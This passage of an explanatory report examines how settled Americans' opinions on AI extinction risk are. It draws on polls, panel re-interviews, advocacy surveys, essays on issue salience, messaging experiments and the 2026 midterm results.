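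Specific examples can also change answers. In a May 2026 poll, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, voters leaned against AI in warfare in general, but more supported than opposed its use to process targeting data in Iran. Questions about extinction usually don't specify how AI would cause it, so respondents have to imagine even more of the details.

### Whether opinions survive an argument

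A real opinion should hold up after a person hears the opposing arguments. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and arguments for and against each policy, all reviewed by experts from each side, before asking for a decision. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered six proposals, and between 74% and 80% favored each one.

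For example, respondents considered a proposal to test AI programs before they make important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The first argument in favor convinced 83% of them and the first argument against convinced 60%, so at least 43% were convinced by both. More people found the supporting argument very convincing (39%) than the opposing one (20%). In the end, 79% favored the proposal, but only 70% rated it above "just tolerable," the midpoint of the survey's acceptability scale. At least 9% therefore favored a policy that they found no better than tolerable.

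These majorities are harder to dismiss than agreement with a single sentence. But the program did not ask for opinions before presenting the arguments, so it could not measure how many people changed their minds. None of the six proposals was about extinction, and most were about practical matters such as loans and fake videos. Support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025.

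Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after they heard arguments. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took part in a discussion that included counterarguments. The researchers matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% gave the same answer as before.

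Newcomers and experts started with similar estimates but responded very differently to the talk. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This supports the critics' view that concern among people new to the subject is loosely held, but it is weak evidence about Americans in general because the audience had chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

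According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that exposure to narratives about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about AI's current harms.

People's explanations are another sign of how much thought lies behind an answer. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. Of the 31% who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed and denied the danger of extinction in their explanation. Many of the others who disagreed objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Disagreement with the statement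 is therefore a poor measure of how many people reject the risk.

The people who agreed had less to say. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyze their comments, but noted that many only repeated that AI was a risk. This may be because some of them had no settled view, though people often give weak reasons for opinions they do hold.

### Asking the same people twice

National poll results on AI can be very steady. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. As in Converse's data, many individuals could have changed their answers while the totals stayed steady.

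Jones's tracking is much more frequent but has the same limitation. Eleven new people answer each day through Prolific, for a total of 8,551 by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support for further AI development fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days, in spring 2024, to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimates that support was rising until about April 2025 and has fallen since. Because the respondents are always new, the decline could reflect a small shift by most people or a large one by a few.

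No published study appears to have asked the general public about extinction from AI and then put the same question to the same people months later. The closest substitute is the Annenberg survey, which interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%, but many individuals changed their answers. The correlation between each person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relationship.

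Under Converse's model, this correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of people with settled views. If those people repeat their answers exactly and everyone else draws a new answer at random from the same overall distribution, the correlation equals the share with settled views, or 64%. The correlation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because the rest were unsure at least once. Counting those people as unsettled lowers the estimate to 56%, still well above the 30% that Converse's typical question implied. Part of the difference may come from the shorter gap between interviews, four months instead of two years.

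In the same survey, answers about how often people had used AI in the past month had a correlation of 0.66 between interviews, so opinions about AI's effect on the country were almost as stable as reports of personal behavior. Opinions on local data centers were less stable, at 0.55, but opposition rose by 12 points between the interviews, so some of that instability was real change.

Converse's results on remote subjects suggest that questions about extinction would get less consistent answers than either of these. Annenberg reinterviewed 93% of its respondents, so a similar panel could test this by asking one question about extinction in both interviews.

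## The defenders' case that a low-ranked concern still matters

Advocates of stricter AI rules mostly accept that voters rank AI low, but they reply that the public still leans heavily toward regulation, in both parties, and that lawmakers should act on it. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* makes this case with two online surveys of likely voters. One covered 2,830 people in ten toss-up House districts (January 17–21, 2026), and the other covered 3,969 people in eight states with competitive Senate races (February 2–8, 2026). In each survey, 81% preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. In the states, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the institute's sister advocacy organization, concluded that voters across the political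 spectrum were "deeply concerned about the risks of AI."

Random guessing alone cannot produce results this lopsided, though some respondents may have leaned toward the safer-sounding option. Even a real preference for guardrails could come from worries about jobs, children or scams, so it is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

A September 2026 Politico poll comes closer to the subject. In it, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity," and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought this almost certain (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Advocates can fairly say that this fear is bipartisan. But the match is ambiguous evidence of settled opinion, because the two groups would also give identical answers if both were guessing. Partisans may agree because their leaders haven't yet told them what to think. The agreement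 also depends on the question, since the parties were much further apart when YouGov asked that month how serious the risks of AI were.

### Three ways unease could have an effect

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a forum essay for people who work on AI safety, accepts the low Gallup figure that critics cite and calls low salience "the bottleneck." It then describes three ways public dislike of AI could still slow unsafe development.

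A low-ranked concern can matter through a "cultural permission structure," in which people who already have leverage find it easier to use when they expect public approval. Early in the twentieth century, journalists who exposed the business trusts knew that resentful readers would buy their papers. Their reporting increased the resentment, which made Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts easier. An employee deciding whether to expose dangerous practices at an AI company might be braver if the public seemed sympathetic.

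Another way a low-ranked concern can matter is through what the author calls "corporate lip-service." Companies tell the public what it wants to hear, and activists, investors and regulators can then hold them to it. ExxonMobil, for example, resisted publishing climate risk reports for years, but did so in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors. The author concedes that much corporate environmentalism was empty, but thinks the realistic alternative was no change at all.

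The last is legislative and regulatory friction. Public opposition is better at stopping things than starting them. It helped defeat the attempt to repeal Obamacare and the Keystone XL pipeline extension. With AI, the friction could come from city bans, ballot measures and investigations by state attorneys general. Even if all of these failed, companies would know that an official in a precarious seat might run as the anti-AI candidate, which might lead them to spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

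Public unease could have these effects even if the critics are right about non-attitudes and most people have no settled view about extinction. A company that fears a hostile public may react to a poll whether the answers behind it are firm or improvised. The author even recommends talking mainly about job loss, surveillance and automated decisions, which frighten people more directly than extinction does, and only suspects that the resulting friction would also reduce the risk of extinction.

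Events in 2026 fit the friction argument fairly well. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), reported no new donations for the previous quarter. By the end of October, Sledge (2026) had reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

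The author admits that stirring up anti-AI feeling can backfire, for instance by encouraging companies to make a show of safety or to present AI development as an arms race with China. One commenter added that ill-informed hostility to AI had driven people to join an online forum that favors faster development.

### Latent opinion and the end of *Roe v. Wade*

A latent opinion has little political effect now, but an event or a campaign could activate it. Jain described something like this by comparing AI to abortion. In 2022, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had already shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but in Jain's account they "didn't really show how bad it would get for Republicans" until it happened. If so, a poll can correctly measure which side the public is on without showing how strongly people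 will react.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Americans had argued about abortion for half a century by 2022, and the ruling made existing opinions more important. An AI disaster might have to create many of the opinions as well as make them matter more. Annenberg's re-interviews suggest that views on AI's effect on the country are partly formed, but nobody has measured how stable views on extinction are. Jain was cautious too, saying that anyone who "knows" the political implications of AI is lying.

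The *Roe* decision was also a single act, and it was obvious who was responsible, so voters knew whom to punish. Responsibility for an AI accident could be much harder to assign. Extinction would leave no voters to respond, so a lesser disaster would have to activate their concern, and they would have to see it as a warning of something worse rather than as one company's problem.

Data centers are a more recent example of a minor issue becoming a major one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes them as a practical non-issue as late as 2025. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Few people can have had long-standing opinions about data centers, but many had opinions about electricity bills and large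 technology companies. Concern about a new issue can apparently grow quickly when people connect it to older grievances. Fear of extinction could grow in the same way if people connect it to their distrust of technology companies, although they get no regular reminder of it comparable to a monthly electricity bill.

### The case against making AI a bigger issue

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that trying to activate any latent public concern about AI is rarely worthwhile. Once an aspect of AI becomes highly salient, Leicht expects the politics around it to become volatile and to follow the general public mood rather than the merits of the policies. AI's effects are hard to trace, so voters could blame it for unemployment it didn't cause. Politicians would fit AI into the causes they already campaign on. AI's unpopularity would then depend more on the economy and other grievances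 than on how dangerous AI actually was.

Leicht's advice to advocates depends on the policy. If public attention is unavoidable, or if a policy can't pass without it, as with large-scale redistribution after job losses, Leicht advises preparing workable proposals before politicians start looking for them. If a slightly wrong policy can do more harm than good, as Leicht believes is the case for international treaties and safety rules for the most advanced AI, advocates should try to keep the subject quiet and negotiate. Public pressure can still be effective at blocking policies. A loose coalition, from Nashville artists to people who fear AI will kill everyone, helped defeat proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws, but its members then disagreed about what to ask for instead.

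Leicht admits to being troubled that this advice would delay the public's say, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution first and voters can then judge the result. A more practical objection is that companies may use the lack of public attention to block regulation altogether. Leicht considers that a rational reason for advocates to raise the issue's profile, and warns companies that refusing to compromise now will bring them worse rules later.

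By contrast, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts that without mass mobilization, lobbyists and officials will tilt policy toward the technology industry. Leicht thinks regulation advocates are already well funded and well placed in Washington, so they can bargain without a popular movement. Neither work tests its assumption, and both assume that the public's present concern has limited direct influence on policy. Leicht's warning would be stronger if the critics were right about non-attitudes, because people without firm views on AI are more easily swayed by a passing grievance.

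### Two experiments on moving people to act

A campaign to activate public opinion has to change what people do as well as what they tell pollsters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned 11,418 people to read nothing or to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

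| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

*Changes compared with people who read no statement, of whom 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign.*

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's engagement, but this holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what worried advocates would use, increased demand for intervention and had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The drop in willingness came from people who had no well-defined view beforehand, which makes it more relevant to the non-attitudes debate than its small size suggests. Asked an open question about AI's effect on work, 30% of the comparison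 group gave answers that the researchers' classifier counted as "don't know" or could not place.

When the researchers re-surveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Stated intentions were also a poor guide to behavior. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did so on Change.org. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the statements' effect on real signing is unknown. The statements dealt with jobs and the economy, not extinction.

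*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, including existential risk. It looked for the messages that would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw the messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

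Forced choices show only relative strength, so the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come last. With three messages per theme, one weak message can also sharply lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything, and people in the accompanying focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, so even the winning theme might mobilize fewer people than its score suggests. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the result favors the kind of campaign their paper recommends.

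Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. This suggests that people don't reject warnings of catastrophe simply because of its scale, and that a familiar danger may be easier to campaign on. The paper proposes starting with everyday harms and pressing for measures that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release and independent audits. It acknowledges that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

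### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI newsletter Transformer, that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

How much AI seemed to matter depended on how pollsters asked about it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that less than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue, and that 3% chose AI in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% said AI had driven their vote, the lowest figure for any option, its chief executive told a webinar (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in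 NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). The exit poll did not ask voters to weigh AI against other issues, so the 56% probably overstates AI's influence.

The local ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted on them. Mills reported that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests over data centers. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An opinion can therefore decide a vote when the issue is on the ballot, even if it rarely changes which party people choose. This is the defenders' best evidence that low-ranked issues can matter,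 but it concerns buildings, utility bills and water rather than extinction risk.

Campaign money is harder to interpret. Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that favored AI safety or took a populist line against the industry, compared with $27.9 million by industry-aligned ones. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. By Hashim's account, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. But any group that opposed Republicans in close races was likely to do well in a Democratic landslide. Newsweek found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had pro-AI records, but that means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records.

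Even the effect of data centers on candidates is uncertain. Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, as Reason noted, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving little difference between the parties.

Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing doesn't list extinction among the campaign issues. WilmerHale still expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lawmakers to question how companies test their models before release. Concern about everyday harms could thus lead to oversight that also covers catastrophic risks, which is the route *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposed.

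In at least one campaign ad, in Montana, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause extinction. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety super PAC network Public First, argues that politics depends on assembling groups of voters who feel strongly about an issue, even if the groups are small. Hashim and colleagues compare such voters to single-issue voters on guns and abortion. The roughly 2% of voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction and ranked AI highly could decide a close race if they voted together, but it would be hard to tell from a landslide whether they had.
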